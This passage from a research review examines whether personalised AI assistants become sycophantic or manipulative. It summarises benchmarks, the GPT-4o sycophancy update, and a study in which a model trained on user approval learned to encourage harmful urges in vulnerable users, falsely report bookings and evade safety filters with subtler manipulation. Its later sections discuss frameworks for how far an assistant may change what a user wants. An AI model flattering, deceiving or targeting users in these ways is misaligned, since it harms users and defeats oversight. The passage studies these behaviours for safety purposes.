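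There is some evidence that asking helps. In the emotional-support trial, 14 of the 19 participants said that clarifying or follow-up questions helped the companion understand them correctly, though one complained of off-track questions. The trial did not compare asking with silent inference. Srinivasan and Thomason's adaptive explanations, described earlier, also relied on users' reports of how much they trusted the system, which it could not infer well. Researchers sometimes use self-reports for their own measurements too. *Beyond Her* (2026), a study of role-play companions, tracked users' feelings through short mood reports because its researchers considered automatic classifiers too limited for detailed tracking over time.

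An assistant can't assume its estimate is right just because the user hasn't objected. Participants in the emotional-support trial rated the companion's understanding of them 5.45 out of 7 on average, but these ratings barely correlated with the accuracy of its estimates. Participants never saw the estimates, so they could judge only whether the replies sounded understanding.

Asking the accountant also won't reveal a loss of skill that she hasn't noticed. To find out whether she could still build a loan schedule, the assistant could invite her to fill in the first three rows, then check them against the correct figures.

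## Does fitting a system to its user lead it to flatter or manipulate them?

If the accountant fills in three rows of a loan schedule and gets one wrong, her assistant should tell her, but what it knows about her could make it less likely to do so. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest. Manipulation means influencing a person by exploiting a weakness in their judgement instead of giving them reasons. The assistant can use a profile of the accountant to predict what she would like to hear, and an estimate of her state to predict when she is least likely to check what it tells her.

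### Agreement with and without a memory

A test of sycophancy has to establish whether the user is right, because a reply that agrees with a correct claim is simply correct. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where a reply endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted. Other researchers use cases where the user is plainly wrong.

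*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested how context from real conversations affects sycophancy. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used a chatbot for whatever they would normally ask one, sending 90 messages on average. The researchers then gave five models ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Each conflict ended with a question such as "Was I wrong?" The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from those conversations. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it never suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

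| Model | Sycophantic replies, no context | Change with full conversations | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

In three models, the profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it summarised. One likely reason is that the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information in the profile. Their other results fit this explanation. Agreement did not depend on how well a model understood the student's personality, and it rose by 5 to 15 points in three models when the context was generated conversations unrelated to the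 student. GPT 5.1's results show that a memory doesn't have to make a model more agreeable. However, commercial memory systems may work differently from the simple one in this study.

The students also rated how closely short explanations of political issues matched their own views. Giving the model a student's conversations made no significant difference on average, but it raised the match when the model had correctly inferred the student's politics. For each extra point of accuracy on a five-point scale, the match rose by 0.20 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.12 for GPT 4.1 Mini, on a scale from 1 to 4. This mirroring could therefore worsen as systems infer their users' views more accurately.

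Researchers can measure what a memory adds by asking the same questions with the memory switched off. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 200 questions that called for an objective answer, each with a list of notes about the user. A model failed a question if any of its three replies deferred to the user's stored beliefs. The median failure rate was 97.8%. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 59% of questions with three replies and 36% with one.

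These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. With memory off, five of the models failed on about 30% of the same questions on average. This figure may be too high, because the judging model still saw the notes and could mark a reply as deferring to a belief that the replying model had never seen. In a smaller test, the researchers swapped notes between users, and failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. So most of the flattery in this benchmark depended on what the notes contained.

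*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models without memory and with four memory systems, using 1,700 questions built around 20 users. Overall scores fell by 26.2% to 61.1% with memory, but those scores also penalise repetition and irrelevant personal remarks. On sycophancy alone, the test measured how well models resisted factual errors connected to the user's profile. GPT-4o-mini scored 81.0 out of 100 without memory and 37.8 to 44.4 with it, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 88.6 to between 55.8 and 62.0. Both models also sided with the user more often in moral dilemmas when they had memory.

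The way models process the notes may be part of the cause. Hu and colleagues measured attention, the weight a model gives to each piece of text as it writes. They found that retrieved memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, after adjusting for length. Attention is only a rough measure of how much a piece of text influences the response, but this pattern is consistent with the scores.

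### A profile that fits and one that doesn't

Adding a profile makes the prompt longer, introduces personal details, and describes the person asking, all at the same time. To separate these changes, Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written for a particular invented user and meant to get the model to agree. Before each message, the model received one of several kinds of context.

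| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the matching person | +6.97 points |
| Profile of a different person | Little change |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| Equally long conversation about maths and science | −1.45 points |
| Matching profile, then maths and science | +2.42 points |
| Matching profile, then that person's conversation | +3.53 points |

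Personal conversations made models more agreeable, even when they came from a different person, so some of the effect comes from personal talk in general. Length alone did not make models more agreeable, and neither did a profile of somebody else. A profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini.

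A matching profile was also more likely to be relevant to the message, since the researchers had written the message for that person. If the profile says that the user is a nurse, a mistaken claim about a dose may seem more credible and also more awkward to contradict. The experiment can't separate these two explanations. The average effect in this experiment is much smaller than those in the other benchmarks, partly because PersistBench kept the cases where memory did the most damage.

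The user's manner made a larger difference than the profile. With no personal context, models wrongly agreed with 34.2% of messages from users who signalled that they were not open to disagreement, and with 14.0% from users who signalled that they were open to it. The messages in the two groups were not identical, so wording may account for some of the gap. Still, the models seem to adapt to the user's state crudely and in the wrong direction. The accountant would be least likely to hear that the growth rate in her valuation was impossible when she was most certain of it.

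### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described the new version as "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that it had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company changed the model's system prompt on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

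According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of user feedback and of memory. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. The company believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because it can favour agreeable replies. It said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI did not report how much each change had contributed. The later memory studies add evidence that memory can increase sycophancy, but none of them tested this update.

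OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because a small trial suggested that users liked it. The trial measured approval, using signals such as thumbs-up rates and choices between replies, so it was poorly suited to exposing a model that had learned to win approval. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such behaviour even when the numbers look good. It also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which should help only if they come to notice the harm.

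### Training on thumbs-up alone

Before this episode, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what happens when a model learns only from user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, who gave some replies a thumbs-up and others a thumbs-down, and was then trained to favour the kinds of reply they approved. The researchers repeated this cycle several times, each time with the updated model.

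They used four settings, chosen because approval and the user's interest could come apart in each:

| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | The user wants to give in to a harmful urge, such as drug use | Encourage it |
| Booking assistance | The booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of booking |
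| Action advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the risks and nudge the user towards it |
| Political questions | The wording reveals the user's opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In the first experiment, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy talk, since many people would prefer honest advice. A second experiment therefore repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users open to exploitation. Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The model learned to encourage harmful urges in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The result held even when the notes did not call anyone gullible.

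An invented example shows why so small a group is enough. Suppose sound advice gets a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of exploitable ones, while harmful encouragement gets one from 5% and 90%. With 2% of users exploitable, the overall approval rates are:

- sound advice for everyone: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.20 = 78.8%
- harmful encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 6.7%
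- harmful encouragement for exploitable users only: 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 80.2%.

If a model can't tell users apart, it does best by giving everyone sound advice. Once it can, it gains 1.4 points by exploiting the few who are vulnerable, and its developer would probably see a slight improvement in satisfaction. Williams and colleagues note that paid raters are less exposed to this because a model usually knows nothing about the rater who will judge it. When a user gives a thumbs-up, however, the model has access to that user's conversation and perhaps a memory profile.

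Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity would not have caught the problem. The model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same on them as the original model, presumably because the benchmark questions lacked the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

### Safeguards that made manipulation subtler

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when safety data made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk. It improved the benchmark scores, however, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the safeguard had worked.

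They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked reliably. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to discourage users from booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Users may never notice this kind of manipulation, whereas they would discover a false confirmation at the airport.

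A filter removes only the conversations its judge flags as harmful, and training on the rest still rewards whatever pleases users. In therapy conversations and political questions, the filter removed most of the blatant cases, but the model learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones.

Reading the model's reasoning would not have been a reliable check either. When the researchers asked it to reason in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, and a reviewer could easily have mistaken it for concern for the user.

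### How far the simulation carries over to people

The simulated users were themselves language models, instructed to reward behaviour that real people might punish. The researchers concede that the action-advice setting is unrealistic. Their argument depends on only a small minority of real users giving this kind of feedback, which is plausible, but they did not measure it. They found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it isn't limited to one small model. When they tried training over conversations of up to ten steps, the training became unstable. The study therefore does not show whether a model would learn to cultivate a user's dependence over months.

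Evidence from human ratings suggests a weaker pressure towards flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of people's choices between replies and calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and they were often largest where the user was right. Ordinary raters reward agreement only slightly more than disagreement. But the 2% that mattered in the simulation would hardly affect these averages.

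The GPT-4o update is the closest real case. It confirms that adding user approval to the reward can contribute to a sycophantic model, even when training uses many other reward signals. However, OpenAI described a general change in behaviour and did not report that the model had singled out vulnerable users.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A company could also set out to change its users' opinions. To test how well this might work, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters from three US states. After participants had used the chatbot normally for four weeks, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a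 regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them afterwards had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

The covert version moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. In terms of support for a payment of $1,500 a month, these shifts are about 1 and 21 percentage points. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance.

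Opportunities for covert persuasion were rare. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics about the economy. When it came up, the sentences about it ran to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

The rarity of covert arguments can't fully explain why they persuaded people less than the open conversation did. Among people who did receive a covert argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings to raise the subject got more than twice as many persuasive exchanges as those with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The survey came straight after the open conversation, but this timing doesn't fully explain the difference either. Among people who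 had an opening within a day of the survey, the effect of the covert version was 0.099, less than a third of the open one, though these people were not a random group.

The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that a company wanting a larger effect would have to push harder, which would make it easier to catch. However, their participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasion, and the instruction was deliberately restrained.

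This is reassuring about a company that wants to promote one policy in unrelated conversations, but less so about flattery, because users bring up the subject themselves. The accountant mentions her valuation every day, so an assistant can endorse it without having to change the subject. In a side experiment, paid participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. Their opinions moved by 0.168 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

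Flattering advice may also affect how people treat each other. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Cheng and others in which sycophantic advice about a conflict made people less willing to act considerately towards the other person.

### Does personal data make persuasion stronger?

The trial by Velez and colleagues tailored its arguments to each person's existing opinion. Other researchers have found conflicting results on whether knowing more about a person helps to persuade them. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a consensus that personalisation is decisive, citing a trial by Salvi and others in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2%. However, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes GPT-4 with demographic information as outperforming human debaters. If the 81.2% comes from that comparison,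 it includes the effect of replacing a person with a machine as well as the effect of the personal data.

Studies by Matz and others, which Akbulut and colleagues also review, found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than generic ones. But a large study by Hackenburg and others found that personal data had a small effect compared with the choice of model, its training and its rhetorical strategy. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports that the most important factor in the Hackenburg study was how much factual material the replies contained. A persuader may therefore gain more from arguments that are good, or look good, than from personal data about its target.

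Personalising a message with wrong information about the recipient can make it less persuasive than a generic one. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) compared appeals for charitable donations in two studies. Personalised messages raised more than generic ones in only one of the studies, while messages personalised for the wrong kind of recipient did worse in both. A system that misreads its user could therefore become less persuasive by adapting, which gives users some accidental protection while systems estimate their state poorly.

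These trials mostly used a single message or conversation, but Akbulut and colleagues had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Depending on the condition, the model knew nothing about the person, remembered earlier sessions, or had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire. How competent and useful people found the model, and how close they felt to it, changed mainly with repeated use and not with personalisation. Personalisation did affect some attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. Memory also had little effect on most outcomes in Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, so familiarity with the model may matter more than the data it has about the user.

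Most of this work tailored messages to lasting traits such as age, personality or politics, so it provides little evidence of how well a system could persuade the accountant by waiting for an evening when she was tired.

### Adapting the manner and keeping the facts

One way to separate adaptation from flattery is to let the user's profile affect how the assistant says something but not what it says is true. The accountant might get two sentences about her impossible growth rate tonight and a full explanation on Saturday, but the assistant would point out the error both times. An assistant could check itself by answering with and without the profile and comparing its conclusions. Jain and colleagues suggest detecting sycophancy in a similar way, but did not test the method as a safeguard.

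Pulipaka and colleagues tested simpler versions of the idea on five models. An instruction to ignore memories unless they were strictly necessary reduced sycophancy, but it also suppressed useful personalisation. A prompt written by an automatic optimiser balanced the two better. It instructed the model to judge each memory's relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs or preferences as fact. The optimiser had learned from examples in the same benchmark, so the prompt may do less well elsewhere.

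Another option is to keep unhelpful memories from reaching the model. Admitting only notes that closely resembled the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but failures to make full use of a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model select the relevant notes left sycophancy almost unchanged. Hu and colleagues found the same trade-off with five other methods. The best of these improved scores by up to 20% but lowered them by up to 8.5% on a separate test of useful memory.

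It would probably be better to filter notes by what they are allowed to influence than by relevance. A note that the accountant is proud of her valuation is highly relevant when she asks about it, and that is when the note does the most harm. "Prefers worked examples" could shape any reply. "Believes the company will grow by 6% a year" could help the assistant explain her mistake, but the assistant should not treat it as evidence about the company.

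Even then, manner and content may be hard to separate in training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a finding by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Their own experiment suggests one way this could happen. They had a language model write grading instructions for 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on instructions that emphasised these values wrongly agreed in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% when the instructions emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and 20 random values did not consistently raise or lower the rate. A developer who trains an assistant to be gentler with tired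 users should therefore check that it still corrects their mistakes.

### Keeping the user's approval out of training

Developers can also avoid rewarding a system for the approval of the person it adapts to. VARS, the memory system that learns from a user's thanks, is rewarded this way and could come to favour notes that lead to flattering answers. Williams and colleagues expect targeting to be worse when a system trains a separate component for each person.

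The alternatives are to use raters who have no stake in the answer, or to measure results, such as whether the accountant can fill in the first three rows by herself a month later. Using these raters removes the incentive to exploit one user's weakness, but not the general tendency to agree, since the grading instructions above produced some flattery without any user feedback. Results are harder to fake but take longer to measure, and many conversations have no checkable result.

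There is little direct evidence that this approach works. When OpenAI withdrew its update, it reversed every change at once, so we can't tell what removing the thumbs-up signal alone would have achieved. Giving up user feedback also loses information, since, as OpenAI points out, a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could keep that information by having people investigate the complaints, without training the model to avoid them.

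Outsiders can also test the finished system. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's writing, so auditors can send the same questions repeatedly and check whether the answers change. With an adaptive system, they would have to vary the user's profile too. But the model in the simulation misbehaved with only one user in 50, and an auditor who didn't know which cues triggered the misbehavior could run thousands of tests without including them.

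## Whose judgement counts when the system changes what the user wants?

An assistant can change what a user wants without flattering or deceiving them. The accountant began by asking to learn financial modelling. After months of receiving finished models, she may come to prefer them, and an assistant that keeps supplying them is then satisfying a preference it helped to create. She would judge the same help differently in week 30 than in week 1.

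Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. If its developer trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up satisfied with an outcome that would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

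### A decision process in which the user can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process, which consists of possible situations, available actions, a rule for how actions change the situation, and one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the fixed reward with a whole family of them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

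M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

- S is the set of situations in the outside world, such as how much of a loan schedule exists.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the user could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the user evaluates the system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that situation s and cognitive state θ become s′ and θ′ after action a.
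- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the value that a user in cognitive state θ places on that step.

Because T covers both the world and the user, one action can finish a spreadsheet and increase the accountant's taste for finished spreadsheets. R_θ can also evaluate steps that happen while the user is in some other cognitive state, so the accountant of week 1 can have a view about what the assistant should do in week 30. The best policy by the lights of a particular θ is the one that maximises

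expected sum over steps t of R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_(t+1))

Carroll and colleagues call the process normatively ambiguous when no single policy is best for every θ the user could reach. The developer then has to decide whose evaluation counts. They assume that the developer knows every possible θ and what leads to it. No real developer does, but the assumption shows that the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge.

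### Ten sessions, two verdicts

In an invented example, a learner values a session of hints at 6 and a session of finished work at 2. One session of finished work turns the learner into a delegator, who values finished work at 8 and hints at 1, and the change lasts. Hints don't change what the learner values. The total value of ten sessions depends on who is judging.

| Who judges | Hints every time | Finished work every time |
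|---|---|---|
| The learner, for all ten sessions | 60 | 20 |
| The delegator, for all ten sessions | 10 | 80 |
| Whoever the user is at the time | 60 | 74 |

The 74 consists of one session that the learner values at 2 and nine that the delegator values at 8.

Choosing hints because the learner favours them by 60 to 20 assumes that the person who started the relationship has authority over all of it. The choice therefore depends on which moment counts as the start. If another product had already made the user a delegator, the same rule would favour finished work by 80 to 10.

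The moment-by-moment verdict, 74 to 60, depends on the assumptions that it doesn't matter how a preference arose and that a point is worth the same to both selves. If each of the delegator's points were worth only three quarters of the learner's, finished work would total 56 and lose. The learner's verdict doesn't require comparing points between selves, because one self makes every judgement.

Under the moment-by-moment rule, the first session of finished work loses 4 points but adds 2 to every later session, so the total breaks even after three sessions and is a net gain from the fourth. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a user who has two possible selves and can't change back. If the changed user's average reward can exceed the best average available without the change, a system that maximises the moment-by-moment total will always change the user, provided it plans far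 enough ahead. Planning less far ahead removes that incentive but can create others. For example, a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later.

The numbers alone can't show whether a change is bad. Suppose another user values finished work at 6 and practice at 2, and one session of practice changes those values to 1 and 8. The totals are the same as in the first example, but many people who disliked that change would welcome this one. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a system that turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and an AI trainer that nudges a tired Diana into exercise she is afterwards glad she did. No formula that uses only the scores can class Diana's trainer as acceptable and what happened to Bob as unacceptable.

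### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose evaluation counts. The third column shows how each rule applies to the learner, assuming the user would have stayed a learner without the assistant.

| Rule | Whose judgement it uses | Choice in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | Finished work | Pays for making users easier to please |
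| Final reward | The user's at the end | Finished work | Ignores every earlier self |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start | Hints | Locks in wishes the user might outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | That of the selves the user would have been without the system | Hints | Gives up on helping users develop further than they would alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Hints | Forbids welcome influence too |
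| Myopic reward | The user's now, one step at a time | Hints | Overlooks delayed harm |
| Privileged reward | That of one chosen self | Depends on the self | Somebody has to choose the self |
| ParetoUD | That of every self the user could become | Depends on the alternative | Often permits only inaction |

ParetoUD, the researchers' own proposal, requires a policy to be at least as good as doing nothing, as judged by every possible self. Among the policies that pass, it excludes any that another could improve on for one self without being worse for the rest. If doing nothing means no help at all, worth 0 to every self, the rule allows both hints and finished work. If it means leaving the user with an existing tool that gives only hints, each session of finished work makes the learner 4 points worse off, so the rule allows only hints.

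Six of the rules can favour hints here, though two do so only for some choices of self or alternative. They may still be unsafe in other cases. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this initial wish will push him into a life he then dislikes and keep him there, so trusting the first self can cause the kind of influence it was meant to prevent.

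Existing training methods implicitly follow one or another of these rules. Recommender systems that count each click as it happens are close to real-time reward. Carroll and colleagues place common forms of RLHF near final reward, because people judge a reply after it has affected them. This would help explain the learned flattery and manipulation described earlier. They conclude that developers must either add value very cautiously or decide openly which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are still mildly hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do so.

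### Giving each self a weight

Philosophers and economists faced this problem in the debate over nudges, which steer a choice without removing any option, for example by listing healthy dishes first on a menu. A common test is whether people consider themselves better off afterwards. *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) distinguishes cases where people had clear preferences beforehand, where they struggle with self-control, and where the nudge produced the preference. The accountant could be in all three situations within a year. She has a clear aim in week 1, gives in to a finished schedule on a tired evening in week 10, and by month eight has a taste for finished schedules that the assistant helped to form. By then, her satisfaction is no longer an independent check on the assistant's influence. *As Judged by Themselves* (Paul and Sunstein, 2025) adds that people may be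 happy with a life-changing choice whichever option they took, so the test can't show which option was better.

Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, proposes asking both before and after, and counting the judgement of every self that a course of action would involve:

value of a course = sum over the selves in it of (weight × value that self gives the course)

In Pettigrew's example, someone who slightly prefers to remain childless (12 to 8) would, after adopting, value parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 4. If the present self gives itself a weight of 3/4, the weighted values are 38 for parenthood and 12 for childlessness, so Pettigrew accepts a nudge towards adoption. In a second example, the person slightly prefers parenthood both before becoming a parent (128 to 120) and after (12 to 8), but becoming a parent makes them value either life far less. The weighted values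 are 99 for parenthood and 120 for childlessness, even though the person would say they prefer parenthood whenever they were asked. A companion user who wants the chatbot more while liking it less, as some people in the month-long trial did, could be in a similar position, glad to continue at every point but getting less from it each time.

In the ten-session example, if the learner gives their own judgement a weight of w, finished work is worth 20w + 80(1 − w) and hints are worth 60, so finished work is better only if w is below 1/3. With Pettigrew's weight of 3/4, finished work is worth 35. If each self is instead weighted by the number of sessions it lasts, the learner gets 1/10 and the delegator 9/10, and finished work is worth 74, the same as in the moment-by-moment calculation. This weighting is less neutral than it looks, since the learner's share is small because the assistant turned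 them into a delegator after one session.

The weights are hard to justify. Pettigrew lets people favour their present self, particularly when they don't recognise themselves in the future one, but requires some weight for every self whose values aren't morally abhorrent. He concedes that others may not know a person's weights and that many people have never set any. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, doubts that there is a stable set of "purified" preferences by which to correct choices. An assistant that tried to infer the accountant's weights from her behaviour would have another problem, because it had been influencing that behaviour for months.

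### When contentment proves little

The philosopher Jon Elster described adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit what they can get, as when a fox decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If the accountant can no longer build a model and says she never much cared for modelling, her preference may have adapted in this way. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that a user who has gradually handed over their judgement may be entirely satisfied, so apparent consent is not evidence of autonomy. It proposes examining how the decision came about: whether the user had real alternatives, whether the reasons were their own, and whether they could have disagreed.

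Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, makes a similar distinction using Edna Ullmann-Margalit's work on big decisions. A person opts when they confront a change and take it up as their own, converts when the change is forced on them, and drifts when they enter it through inertia. The accountant opted if she was promoted, compared the two ways of working and chose to delegate, but she drifted if finished schedules became the default because they arrived faster, even though she accepted every one.

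This test separates cases that satisfaction scores can't, but it doesn't measure how well things turn out. Ji points out that a life someone drifted into may be satisfying and one they opted for may be painful. So drift alone doesn't show that the accountant is worse off, but it does give the assistant a reason to present the choice to her properly at least once.

### Influence within a relationship

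Kirk and colleagues study these conflicts as part of a relationship between user and AI. They use the term "socioaffective alignment" for how an AI system behaves within the social and psychological system it forms with its user, where each influences the other. They argue that personalisation strengthens three features of close relationships: what each side does affects the other, neither is easy to replace, and the past shapes what happens next. People take advice more readily from those they feel close to, so such an AI may change its user's wishes more than a search engine could. It may also change how the user rates it, so both the goal of training and the evidence of success could shift.

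They describe a failure they call social reward hacking, in which a system uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions for short-term gains, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the cost of long-term well-being. Neither the developer nor the user needs to intend this. They then set out three dilemmas, each linked to a basic psychological need:

- competence: whether to satisfy the present self or challenge it for the sake of the later one
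- autonomy: how users can make choices that are their own when the system keeps shaping their preferences
- relatedness: how to balance a useful AI companion against bonds with other people.

Kirk and colleagues leave open how to discount later well-being against present well-being, but they suggest deliberate friction to discourage people from relying on AI where their abilities might decline. They add that a system could encourage change through evidence and argument "if this is sought by the user". That condition makes the proposal more acceptable, but it brings back the original problem, because the delegator, unlike the learner, doesn't seek help with learning.

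Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, try to say how much influence is acceptable. They describe preferences as layered, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to values, and as things that people partly construct by interacting with tools and with one another. Influence is then unavoidable and not bad in itself. They criticise ParetoUD because doing nothing always passes, so it would often recommend doing nothing. Instead, a system should pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being within five limits:

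- Inner coherence: it shouldn't set a user's wants, goals and values against one another beyond a set tolerance.
- Reflective endorsement: the user should be able to look back at the end without wishing it had gone otherwise.
- Bounded influence: it may shift preferences only so far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- Epistemic integrity: it mustn't add to factual errors that underlie the user's preferences.
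- Empowerment: the less sure it is of what the user wants, the more it should preserve their ability to choose later.

In the ten-session example, reflective endorsement gives the learner no protection, because the delegator is the one who looks back and is content. Bounded influence has to do that work. It sets two caps:

gap(t) = distance between the user's expected preferences with the system and under a baseline, at time t

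sum of gap(t) over all t ≤ B, and every gap(t) ≤ δ_max

If the distance is the sum of the changes in the two scores, the delegator is 5 + 6 = 11 away from the learner. That distance lasts from session two to session ten and adds up to 99, so a modest B or δ_max would rule out finished work in session one. Kanwal and Tran describe δ_max as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance at any time, even if the change was slow.

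The same caps would block a teacher who gave someone a lasting love of modelling, unless the baseline were chosen to allow it. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline in education might be a human tutor. They acknowledge that the baseline, the caps and the list of limits all involve value judgements, and that a baseline of no intervention is wrong where existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination. Their proposal gives a developer specific numbers to defend, but nobody has yet shown how to measure the gap for a real person.

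### Users who have not yet formed a goal

All these approaches assume that the user already wants something. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* that people often go to an AI system before they know what they want, and find out by sketching and making partial attempts. The title refers to the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water and falls asleep while it floods the room. When someone with only a vague idea asks for an essay, the assistant decides its argument, structure and tone for them.

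They identify three resulting failures. In premature execution, the system carries out a request before the user has worked out their goal. In false satisfaction, the result pleases the user now but works against their longer-term interests. In anchoring, an early suggestion limits what the user goes on to consider. Initial reward can't protect the first preference of a user who is still working out their goal, because none is on record. Inferring one from past conversations would help little, since people tend to be least clear about their goals on unfamiliar tasks, which those conversations don't cover.

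Asking more questions isn't enough either. Jo and colleagues tried two methods that train assistants to collaborate or to clarify requests. One often produced polished work before the user had made the main decisions, and the other tended to ask generic questions that delayed useful help. These were selected examples, not a measured comparison. Their own proposal is for an assistant to work out which stage of the task a user has reached, tell them, and do more of the work as their ideas become firmer. It would ask or act according to which had the lower expected cost:

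expected cost of a wrong response + λ × cost of asking for more context

They leave the choice of λ, which sets how much the user's patience matters, to future studies with people.

Jo and colleagues would measure false satisfaction as the drop in a user's satisfaction between the end of the interaction and some later date. This would identify a user who regrets an essay a week later, but not one who set out to learn and came to delegate the work, because that user is as satisfied with finished work in session ten as in session two. To detect that change, the follow-up would also have to include a question about the user's original aim or a test of what they can do alone.

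### The charge of paternalism

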